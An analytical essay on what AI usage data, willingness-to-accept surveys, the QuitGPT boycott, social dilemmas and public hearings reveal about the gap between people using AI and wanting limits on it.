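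OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT without asking them to recall it. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. AI classifiers sorted the messages so that no researcher read them. In the year to June 2025, the number of work messages more than tripled, but their share fell from 47% to 27% because other messages grew eightfold. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, although an earlier ranking based on online posts had put therapy and companionship first.

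These figures describe messages rather than people, and users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. The sample left out business accounts, minors, people who had not logged in, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People who opt out are probably warier of AI companies than average, so the study omits some of the users whose behavior most clearly shows their reservations.

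OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and still excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it understates business and technical use. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, but that sample excluded people who opened an account and then sent nothing for four weeks.

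Outside data on American mobile users is less favorable to AI apps. The data company Apptopia found that half of light users in April 2026 stopped using the apps within the month, while almost none of the heaviest users did, though about a quarter of lapsed users return in any given month. This is consistent with some people finding the apps very useful and many finding them easy to do without, but habit could also produce the same pattern.

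Researchers outside the AI companies have had to ask users for their logs. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. When they drew topics from the conversations themselves instead of using OpenAI's categories, they found differences that those broad categories hide: health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants were online gig workers, two-thirds of them men, so the percentages aren't representative of whole countries. The sample also leaves out people who use AI only inside WhatsApp or a search engine.

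The answer also depends on which chatbot one studies. Programming accounted for 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, according to Anthropic figures collected in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The categories differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the two products attracting different people.

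None of these studies can establish what users would have done otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump may prefer it to a doctor, or may be unable to afford one.

### The price of a month without AI

To find out how much people would miss a product, economists ask what payment they would accept to go without it, a sum called willingness to accept. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored doing this online for digital goods, many of which have no price. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a certain sum. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

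Because chance decided who saw which offer, the groups should be alike in everything else. The share of people who refuse at each amount therefore traces out a demand curve, and the researchers fitted a smooth line through the seven points. The amount at which half of users would accept is the median value, which was $11.40. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average value, which was $124.50. The researchers then multiplied the average by the number of American users and by twelve months:

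$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

This is an estimate of consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

The average is eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. For example, if five people would want $2, $5, $11, $100 and $500 to give up AI for a month, the median is $11 and the average is about $124, which is close to the real result. The average is the right number for calculating a total, but a politician who hears "$172 billion" should also hear that half of users would give up AI for a month for the price of a lunch. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion.

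Nobody in the study received money or gave anything up, so hypothetical bias may have inflated the answers, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. But 12% of respondents refused even the $500 offer, and capping their value at $500 lowers the estimate. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, since the wording stayed the same. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the estimated total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user had slipped a little since March, and the growth came from new users.

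Real money would make the answers more credible. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized AI models, asked participants to bid for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Only participants who had bid at least the cost of providing it could buy the subscription, and they paid that cost however much they had bid. Participants therefore did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them, since they might miss a good deal if they bid less or overpay if they bid more.

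Economists could reverse this design and pay people to give up AI. They would have to check that participants avoided it for a month, which would be difficult because search engines show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them.

Even with real payments, the answers would have a deeper problem because each person imagines quitting alone. The clerk might want $300 to give up her chatbot for a month because her colleagues would keep theirs and finish sooner. If the whole office stopped using chatbots, she might not want any payment.

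Economists have found this kind of reversal with social media. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, in which users were willing to pay to have platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. The underlying research on TikTok and Instagram (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), which used real incentives, found that students benefited from the platforms by the standard measure, but were worse off once the researchers counted the harm people suffer from being left out when others use a platform.

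AI may differ from social media. A student who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who are still there, while a chatbot explains fractions equally well whether or not anyone else uses it. The risk of a trap seems greatest where people compete, as in job applications, graded essays and offices that reward speed. A survey could test for it by asking some people what it would take for them to quit alone, and others what it would take if their whole class or firm quit too.

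### Leaving a chatbot, and complaining about it

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product or organization gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers can see exit in their revenue but have to guess why people left. People who complain give a reason, but managers can ignore them if they seem unlikely to leave. Loyal customers tend to complain before they leave.

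Some users of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had little choice but to complain, because no other company offered it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users objected. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the model. People wrote about the relationship they had built with it over time and whether its replacements were adequate. OpenAI could not have learned this from daily user counts. But the number of posts doesn't show how many people objected, and users who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to join in.

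QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in early February 2026, and its organizers soon counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. Resist and Unsubscribe, an allied campaign, accused ChatGPT of funding President Trump and helping the immigration agency ICE. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that people cited as a grievance a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump political group. Many more people left after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 28, just after Anthropic had declined one.

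App-data companies measured the effect. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) used data from the research firm Sensor Tower to cover the first days, and Futurism reported the firm's figures for the next two months. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracked each app's share of daily users.

| Measure for ChatGPT's app | Period in 2026 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
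| US uninstalls | February 28 | Up 295% from the day before | Lee |
| US daily users | First days of the backlash | Down 2% from a week earlier | Lee |
| Uninstalls | March | Up 413% from a year earlier | Futurism |
| Uninstalls | April | Up 132% from a year earlier | Futurism |
| Share of daily US chatbot-app users | January to April | From 45.3% to 38.1% | Apptopia |

The uninstall figures look dramatic because few people delete an app on a normal day. Comparisons with the previous year also overstate the boycott, since ChatGPT had many more users in 2026 who could delete it. The fall in market share is better evidence of lasting damage, but it started before the campaign. Fortune (2026) had already reported in early February that ChatGPT was losing market share to Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

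According to Apptopia's monthly figures, ChatGPT's share fell by about 1.7 points a month between September and January, 3.3 points a month from January to March, and 0.6 points in April. This could reflect a boycott that sped up an existing decline for about two months and then faded, or Claude simply attracting more people in those months. The available data don't show which. Either way, the boycott did not stop ChatGPT's growth worldwide. Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that the app reached one billion monthly users in May. QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

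The organizers' count is a poor measure of how many people quit ChatGPT. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but this total combined people who had canceled, promised to stop or posted about the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

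Few of those who left seem to have given up AI. Daily use of chatbot apps in the United States grew 5% between February and March, while Claude's share rose from roughly 4% to 10%. Many people added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, according to Sensor Tower data in The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows*.

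Sen's idea of commitment helps in interpreting the boycott. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is the better tool but cancels over the Pentagon deal is making a consumer choice for a citizen's reasons. Analysts who treat the cancellation as a judgment on the product will misunderstand it, as will campaigners who count it as opposition to AI.

### Useful to the person who pays

Behavior is most informative about whether a product is useful to the people who use it, especially when they keep paying. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, after the boycott, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribers, as were 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude, a close substitute. YipitData may have missed some cancellations, and because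 subscriptions renew by default, some people stayed subscribed because they forgot to cancel. Still, these retention rates would be hard to explain if ChatGPT weren't useful to most of the people who pay for it.

This evidence contains almost no information about people who don't use AI. About 40% of the mobile users that Apptopia tracks have never used an AI app. Some may object to AI on principle, and others may have no need for it or may never have thought about it, but the data doesn't distinguish between them.

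Behavior also doesn't capture externalities, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues note are missing from their estimate. They estimate that 115 million of the 206 million American adults aged 18 to 64 use AI, which leaves 91 million non-users. If AI cost those non-users an average of about $160 a month, through lost work, higher electricity bills or anything else, their losses would cancel the entire $172 billion. That is a large average loss, and many non-users may benefit from AI, for example through cheaper services. But the survey covered only users, so its results don't show whether the public as a whole gains.

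Preferences about rules are even harder to express through a purchase. A person who wants independent audits of every AI company can at most switch to a company that accepts them voluntarily. She then has to accept that company's prices, features and politics too, and her switch doesn't require other companies to be audited.

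## Why do people use AI and still say they want limits on it?

A Rutgers survey found that many Americans use AI and that many want to restrict it. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, and 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. For each decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved.

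Most people who have used AI also want limits on it. If 72% of adults have used AI and more than 90% would not let it make parole decisions alone, at least 62% belong to both groups. Their views are consistent because the risks differ. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email risks a clumsy email, and can read it before sending it. An automated parole decision puts somebody else's freedom at risk, and that person can't opt out. Many respondents also cared about how much control AI would have. For instance, 34% would let it assist with hiring if it didn't make the final decision.

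Two answers in a July 2026 poll are harder to reconcile. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports that 73.4% of adults used AI at least monthly and 62.2% opposed building more data centers in the United States. Those figures add up to 135.6%, so more than a third of adults must do both. Chatbots run in data centers, so these people object to something their own use makes more likely.

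### The case for believing behavior

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm a16z, which backs AI companies, argues that behavior is a better guide than polls. According to an online summary of a16z's January 2026 podcast episode *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, he said that American voters sound panicked about AI in polls, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI". He expected people to keep talking this way for some time, but their behavior to prevail.

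Fewer people use AI, and fewer fear it, than this contrast suggests. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38% of adults never used AI for personal activities in November 2025. Fischman's *The AI Paradox*, published by the survey company CloudResearch, reports that 74% of Americans surveyed the next month were only slightly afraid of AI or not afraid at all.

Andreessen's argument is a reasonable way to predict whether people will keep using chatbots, since it looks at what they do now. But his conclusion also assumes that use reveals what people really think of AI. If it did, regular users would be much less worried than everyone else. Yet in the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. And while use rose by 22 points, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

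### Consumers who vote

In *Economic Theory and Environmental Law*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff (1981) described a similar gap in environmental policy between what people want for themselves and what they think is best for their community. Americans supported laws that kept the air over wilderness areas clean, although many would never visit those areas and were more likely to use energy whose production would pollute them. Sagoff thought economists would miss such convictions if they based policy on what people buy, and would misunderstand them if they put a price on them.

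*Environmental Ethics* quotes some of Sagoff's examples. In one, he bribed a judge to fix traffic tickets and then helped vote the judge out of office. Sagoff also asked a class about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a near-wilderness part of Sequoia National Park. Many students said they would happily visit, but almost all said no when he asked whether the government should allow it.

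The philosopher Russell Keat, who retells the classroom test in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), thought it was unfair to consumers because Sagoff had asked the students about their own holidays but not about other people's. A citizen deciding on the resort should also consider the families who would enjoy it. The students would then have faced a conflict between two public goods, wilderness and the pleasure people get from consumption, and might have settled it either way.

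Keat's objection applies to AI polls. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. "Innovation" is a vague word for what other people might lose under strict regulation. Some of the 59% might answer differently if pollsters mentioned a patient who relies on a chatbot because the nearest doctor is two hours away.

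Economists complain instead that Sagoff didn't need two roles. Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving* summarizes a reply by the economist Raymond Kopp, who held that preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society. On this view, the claims clerk from earlier sections has one set of preferences, which includes both using a chatbot and living in a country with strict AI rules. But when she opens the app, she doesn't get to choose whether her country has those rules. This description seems right, and it damages Andreessen's argument as much as Sagoff's version does, because her use still reveals only her preference for using the chatbot.

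The economist Michael Munger comes closer to defending Andreessen. In *Citizen or Consumer?*, he argues that consumers have better information than voters and get what they choose, while voters pick among vague candidates. The point about information holds for whether a chatbot writes good letters, which users can check, but much less for how AI works. When Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. People learn about their own tool by using it, but apparently learn little about the technology that a law would regulate.

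### A car that would sacrifice its passenger

People may also want a rule for everyone but an exception for themselves. In a social dilemma, each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan looked for this pattern in six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). They described a self-driving car that must either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. If the choice is between ten pedestrians and one passenger, someone who walks about as often as they ride is more likely to be one of the pedestrians, so they would be safer overall if cars minimized deaths. But each buyer would be safer still if their own car always protected its passengers while other people's cars minimized deaths.

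In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but only 23% favored the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian. In another survey, people imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they would be to buy different cars, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for one that would protect them. A third group divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

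The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that binds everyone, but on average, respondents opposed a law that would enforce the sacrifice. They rated their likelihood of buying a car at 21 under such a law and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

Respondents who admired the sacrifice as a moral act still didn't want the government to require it, which suggests that mentioning the law in a question doesn't automatically make people think like citizens. These respondents knew exactly what they could lose under the law. Respondents in most polls on AI regulation don't know this, and their support might also shrink if they did.

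The car surveys have an important weakness as evidence about behavior, because they compare one stated preference with another and nobody bought a car. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. Bonnefon and colleagues also noted that opinions on such a new issue might not last.

### Paying for everyone to quit

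A person can also use a product every day and wish that it didn't exist. In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, individual American students valued TikTok and Instagram but were worse off because the platforms existed. The experiment's design shows how researchers could look for the same thing in AI.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked students who used a platform three questions about giving it up for four weeks:

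1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your account if everyone else kept theirs?
2. How much would you need if all other participating students at your university had also been asked to deactivate, for pay?
3. Would you want all participating students, including you, to deactivate, and how much would you pay for that or need to be paid?

A computer would choose the payment offered at random, so students did best by naming their true price, as in the bidding for AI subscriptions described earlier. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%, so they had reason to think their answers to the third question might have real consequences.

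The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to leave the platform while others stayed, and $39 to leave when others had been asked to leave too, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the amounts were $47, $37 and $6. These amounts can be turned into a payoff table in which a campus without the platform counts as zero.

| Average user's choice | TikTok, others stay | TikTok, others leave | Instagram, others stay | Instagram, others leave |
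|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −$24 | about $39 | −$6 | about $37 |
| Leave | −$79 | $0 | −$53 | $0 |

The −$79 comes from adding two amounts. A TikTok user is already $24 worse off than on a campus without TikTok and would need another $55 to quit while others stay, so quitting alone must feel $79 worse than being on a campus without it. The amounts for staying while others quit are approximate, since some students would refuse to quit and friends at other universities would still be on TikTok.

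The average user is better off staying, whatever the others do. But if everyone stays, they are all $24 worse off than if everyone had left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It occurs only when people suffer from not using a product that others use, and the researchers found that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying.

Not every user was trapped, but the platform's existence was a net loss for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. People who didn't use the platforms were also willing to pay to have others leave. To check that students didn't just dislike technology, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps, which few people feel left out for not using. Only 5% wanted to live in a world without map apps.

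The estimated share of trapped users is probably too high, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused liked the platform more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would have preferred a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Still, the result disproves the claim that people who use a product must be glad it exists.

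Fischman reports a survey question that comes fairly close to asking whether generative AI is a trap of this kind. In December 2025, CloudResearch had an AI interviewer ask 1,008 Americans whether they would press a button to stop all AI development permanently, and 39% said they would press it or seriously consider doing so. Only 2% of the sample had never used AI, so nearly all of these people had used it. Some participants said they used AI because their work required it or they couldn't avoid it.

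But someone could press the button to stop development and still keep today's chatbot. A clerk who finds it useful but fears that the next version will replace her might prefer this. In the same survey, 45% expected AI to make their future better and 17% expected it to make it worse, which is hard to reconcile with most users being trapped. It's also doubtful that the sample represents the country, since the answers are unweighted and the share of respondents who have never used AI is far lower than in other surveys.

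### Caring a little, or finding it hard to act

The privacy paradox is the finding that people who say they care about privacy often give up personal data for very little. Andreessen could cite it as a case where polls were misleading.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2017) tested whether students' privacy choices matched their stated views when thousands of them at MIT were offered a digital wallet for holding bitcoin. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers randomized the order in which wallets appeared on the screen, and that order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their own stated views on privacy. Giving students more information about the trade-offs did not make them act more in line with those views.

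Many of the students may never have cared much about privacy, and said they did because saying so required nothing of them. But the effect of the random order is a reason to be cautious about behavior too, since it can depend on presentation just as survey answers depend on wording. If a student adopts one wallet when it is at the top of the list and another when it isn't, the choice reflects a wish to finish signing up more than a considered view of surveillance. The incentive result is also harder to interpret because it was the friends who lost privacy.

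Something similar probably happens with AI. A user may dislike a company training its models on private conversations but never look for the setting that prevents it. If the company put the choice on the first screen, with neither answer preselected, it would be clearer whether such users care little or are put off by the inconvenience. However, the privacy paradox can't explain people's answers about parole. No setting lets them keep AI out of the parole system, so there is no behavior to compare with what they say.

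### Polls that make people sound more worried

Andreessen may also be right that polls exaggerate. Their results depend on the wording, as described earlier, and on which feeling they ask about. In the survey that Fischman reports, participants could seem alarmed because only 28% mostly or completely trusted AI, or relaxed because just 9% were very or extremely afraid of it.

That makes any single percentage unreliable as a measure of worry. But it doesn't explain why Rutgers found almost the same level of worry among daily users as among everyone else, since both groups answered the same question. It also doesn't easily explain the rise in anger between surveys, although the Rutgers samples came from online panels and their makeup may have changed. The answers on final decisions are far too lopsided for a wording effect of the usual size to reverse. Even if a better question tripled support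 for letting AI alone decide on parole, more than two-thirds of Americans would still not allow it.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

These explanations can all be true, for different people or different limits. But they make different predictions, which an experiment on chatbot users could test by changing one thing at a time.

| If people use AI and want limits because... | Then researchers should find that... |
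|---|---|
| Use and rules are different questions | Users support the same rules after learning what the rules would cost them and other users |
| Each wants an exception for themselves | Users ignore a voluntary limit but vote for one that binds everyone, including them |
| They are trapped | Users want payment to quit alone but would pay for their whole class or office to quit |
| Acting on their views is a nuisance | Many users change their behavior once it takes a single click |
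| Their views are weak | Few users change their behavior even then, or they do so only when it costs nothing |
| Polls exaggerate their worry | Support for limits drops when the question is specific and the answer has consequences |

The car surveys show why the second row needs a real vote. Respondents favored the sacrifice in principle but rejected the law, so a researcher who had asked only about morality would have wrongly predicted support for the law.

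The first explanation accounts for the Rutgers answers with the fewest assumptions. Someone who drafts emails with AI but wants a human to decide on parole isn't seeking an exception for themselves or using AI only because others do. The other explanations are more plausible when people's own use is part of what they object to. For example, a student may want AI banned from graded essays but use it anyway because classmates do. That could be a social dilemma or a trap. The difference matters to a school because students in a trap would welcome an enforced ban, while many who mainly wanted an exception for themselves would look for ways around it.

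### Fear of self-driving taxis

Self-driving taxis seem like a good test of Andreessen's argument, since riding in one takes more trust than asking a chatbot a question. In early 2025, the motoring organization AAA reported that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and that 13% would trust one. At about the same time, Alphabet reported that its robotaxi company, Waymo, was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week.

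These figures are compatible. They imply roughly a million trips a month in a country with more than 260 million adults, so the riders could all have come from the minority who weren't afraid. Most Americans also lived where no such taxi operated, so the fact that they had never taken one didn't show whether they feared or trusted them.

Polls about riding in self-driving cars are not much help either. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 4% of adults said they had ridden in one in the past month. That would be more than ten million people, several times the number Waymo's trips could account for, even if the service had doubled by then and no passenger had ridden twice. Some respondents were probably thinking of an ordinary car with driver assistance, and a few may have answered carelessly. Survey questions about behavior can go wrong in the same ways as other survey questions.

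People who already trust driverless cars are more likely to ride in one, so if riders were less afraid than non-riders, the ride might have reassured them or they might never have been afraid. A company could find out by offering free rides by lottery in a city where it operates, then surveying everyone who entered, including winners who didn't ride. The survey should ask separately whether they would ride in a driverless car and whether the city should limit the number of them. Chatbot users' answers suggest that a pleasant trip could change people's willingness to ride much more than their views on limits.

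## What can a protest tell that a survey cannot?

Going to a hearing or a march takes far more effort than answering a poll or opening a chatbot, so officials can learn something from who shows up. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann worked out what they can learn, treating protest as a costly signal. Such a signal is informative because people would not go to the trouble of sending it for just any reason.

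### What turnout reveals

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to approve a warehouse. Residents know things about the site that the council doesn't, such as whether cellars nearby flood after heavy rain. They also differ in how strongly they already favor or oppose the warehouse.

The council can learn about the site only from the attendance of certain moderates, because only their attendance depends on what they know. These residents would accept a harmless warehouse but would give up an evening to stop a harmful one. Lohmann calls residents extremists if no information would change their position. Some extremists oppose any warehouse and attend to push the council their way. Others want the warehouse whatever harm it would do, and may know about the flooding but stay home in the hope that the council never hears of it. Many other residents stay home because they barely care about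 the outcome.

In Lohmann's model, the leader changes policy once the estimated number of active moderates passes a threshold. One extra person rarely changes the outcome, but any one of these moderates might, and for someone with a lot at stake, that small chance can be reason enough to spend an evening taking part.

The leader also discounts the extremists. Suppose 120 people object to a project, and the council knows that about 40 of them object to everything. It learns from the other 80. If 60 people object to the next project, including the same 40, turnout has halved, but the number of informative objectors has fallen by three-quarters, from 80 to 20.

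The same reasoning explains why surprising participants carry more weight. A man who has objected to every building for twenty years would come whether or not this one was harmful, so his objection isn't evidence of harm. A local builder's objection is stronger evidence if she objects to one in ten harmful projects but only one in a hundred harmless ones. If the council had thought the warehouse as likely to be harmful as not, her objection should raise the odds of harm to ten to one. Organizers know this and look for unexpected speakers, so the council should also check whether she has another motive, such as a rival site to sell.

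The council can't use the regular objector's attendance as evidence about what the warehouse would do to other people, but the harm to him still counts. If he lives next door, the trucks will wake him as often as they wake anyone else.

*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) shows that policymakers can't learn from petitions or protests if each person's information is too imprecise, however many informed citizens there are. Sharing information beforehand may help. In experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, sharing within social groups changed who protested and led policymakers to better choices.

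Protest is especially informative where people can't speak freely. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* analyzes 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. East Germans could hardly tell a pollster what they thought of the regime, and the demonstrations made public some of what people had known only privately. Once that was widely known, further marches added little and the movement slowly faded. Americans can safely tell pollsters that they dislike AI, so officials learn much less from a march about how many people are worried.

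### A room that is 80% opposed

Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, 40% of whom oppose the warehouse. If 3% of opponents and 0.5% of supporters attend the hearing, 120 opponents and 30 supporters come. Opponents make up 80% of the attendees, twice their share of the town.

The council can count the people in the room, but it wants to know about the town. The two are linked by a simple equation:

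opponents per supporter in the room = opponents per supporter in the town × (opponents' attendance rate ÷ supporters' attendance rate)

In this case, 4 = ⅔ × 6. The council knows the 4 but neither of the other numbers. To calculate the ⅔, it needs the 6, which is how many times more likely opponents were than supporters to attend.

| Opponents' attendance rate compared with supporters' | Opposition in the town |
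|---|---|
| The same | 80% |
| 2 times as high | 67% |
| 4 times as high | 50% |
| 6 times as high | 40% |
| 12 times as high | 25% |

If the council only wants to know whether most residents are opposed, it has to judge whether opponents were more than four times as likely to come as other residents. A bigger crowd wouldn't help, because if ten times as many people came from each side, the room would still be 80% opposed and every row of the table would still be possible.

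A council could estimate the ratio from an earlier hearing about a project that residents later voted on, though the ratio may change with the stakes. It could also survey a random sample of residents, but that would measure the town's opinion directly, with no need to infer it from the hearing.

### Who speaks at housing meetings

Massachusetts offers a rare chance to compare hearings with votes, because its towns must publish detailed minutes. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, collected the public comments on new housing at planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. Of these, 63% opposed the housing and about 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in the same places chose to keep a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Even in Cambridge, where 80%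 voted to keep the law, only 40% of comments supported the housing.

The referendum may not have measured support for these projects, because a person can favor affordable housing across the state and still think that a particular building is too tall. If it did, the equation above implies that opponents were about 5.5 times as likely to comment as supporters. If 60% of residents instead opposed the specific projects, opponents were only about three times as likely. The vote and the comments differ partly because different people took part and partly because the questions were different.

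Speakers were eight years older than other voters on average, and 57% were men, compared with 49% of other voters. In the town of Arlington, renters made up 39% of residents but 22% of speakers. Weighting the comments by age and gender would do little good, because neither predicted whether a speaker opposed the housing.

Einstein and colleagues explain the opposition by who gains and who loses. The traffic and construction noise affect a few streets, while any drop in rents is spread thinly across a region. Many people who would move into the new homes live elsewhere and have no reason to follow the town's meetings. Massachusetts law also requires towns to mail hearing notices to owners of neighboring property, but not to people looking for an apartment.

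Still, the speakers told officials things that a survey would have missed. Nearly a quarter of opposing comments were about traffic and almost 15% about flooding, often on a particular street. One woman in Newburyport reported that "Boyd Drive already experienced flooding". A pollster would not have thought to ask about that street, and if she was right about the flooding, it doesn't matter that she wasn't typical of the town. Officials can check such a claim, so a hearing is a good way to find out about harms, even though it is a bad way to count opinions.

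### Popular wind farms that nobody builds

Wind power in Britain shows a similar mismatch on a national scale. In *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (2005), Bell, Gray and Haggett asked why only a quarter of contracted wind capacity had begun operating when about 80% of the public supported wind energy. They called the difference between high support in surveys and low success in planning decisions the "social gap". The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since a wind farm can also fail for lack of money or a grid connection, but local opposition did stop many projects.

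Bell and colleagues offered three explanations, which the Irish energy research center MaREI summarizes in *Public Response to RE Developments* (2018). A democratic deficit means an opposing minority controls the decision, as the 120 opponents of the warehouse might. Qualified support means people favor wind energy on certain conditions, such as limits on where turbines go, which a general survey question leaves out. Self-interest, often called NIMBY ("not in my backyard"), means people want wind farms but oppose any near them.

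Self-interest is the only one of these explanations in which people want others to accept what they themselves refuse, though people often assume it explains the whole gap. Under a democratic deficit, supporters and opponents can each be consistent. The explanations call for different responses. A survey of local residents would reveal a democratic deficit, while people with qualified support might accept fewer turbines or another site. Self-interest is harder to deal with because if every community refuses, nobody gets the wind power that most people want. This is a social dilemma like the one over self-driving cars.

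Bray (2018), in *The Democratic Deficit in Wind Farm Siting*, studied campaigns around English wind farms and found that supporters stay quiet partly because they believe they are in the minority. If supporters see mostly opponents at one hearing, they may decide that the town is against them and stay home from the next, which could keep hearings lopsided. Bray also found that opposition was related to dissatisfaction with national energy policy as well as local effects, so some people at a hearing about a single wind farm may be protesting against national policy.

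### Why supporters stay home

Supporters may also stay home because they have little to gain, and officials can learn from that. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), Lohmann assumes that people can act for or against a policy or abstain, and that abstentions also inform the policymaker.

Suppose the warehouse would cost each of the 4,000 opponents $500 in noise and lost property value, and save each of the 6,000 supporters $100 on deliveries. Opponents would lose $2 million in total and supporters would gain $600,000, so a survey would show majority support for a project that makes the town worse off. Opponents would have 77% of the money at stake, which the room that was 80% opposed would reflect better than the survey.

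But if the warehouse also saved $30 for each of 100,000 people in the surrounding region, the total gain would rise to $3.6 million and exceed the loss. Hardly any of those people would drive to a hearing over $30, so an official can't conclude from the absence of supporters that the benefits are small.

Other people have a lot at stake but can't get to a hearing, don't know about it or expect nobody to listen. Holding meetings online removes the need to travel, but it changed little in the Massachusetts towns, where online speakers were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than other voters.

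Unorganized and poor people may also be missing from the other signals. The speakers at the housing meetings had voted in 50% of elections, compared with 27% for other registered voters, so an official who checks a hearing against an election result hears from many of the same people twice. People with little money also have less influence as customers, and some are hard for pollsters to reach. If nobody from a group attends a hearing, the official has no views from that group to give extra weight to, even knowing how unlikely its members were to come.

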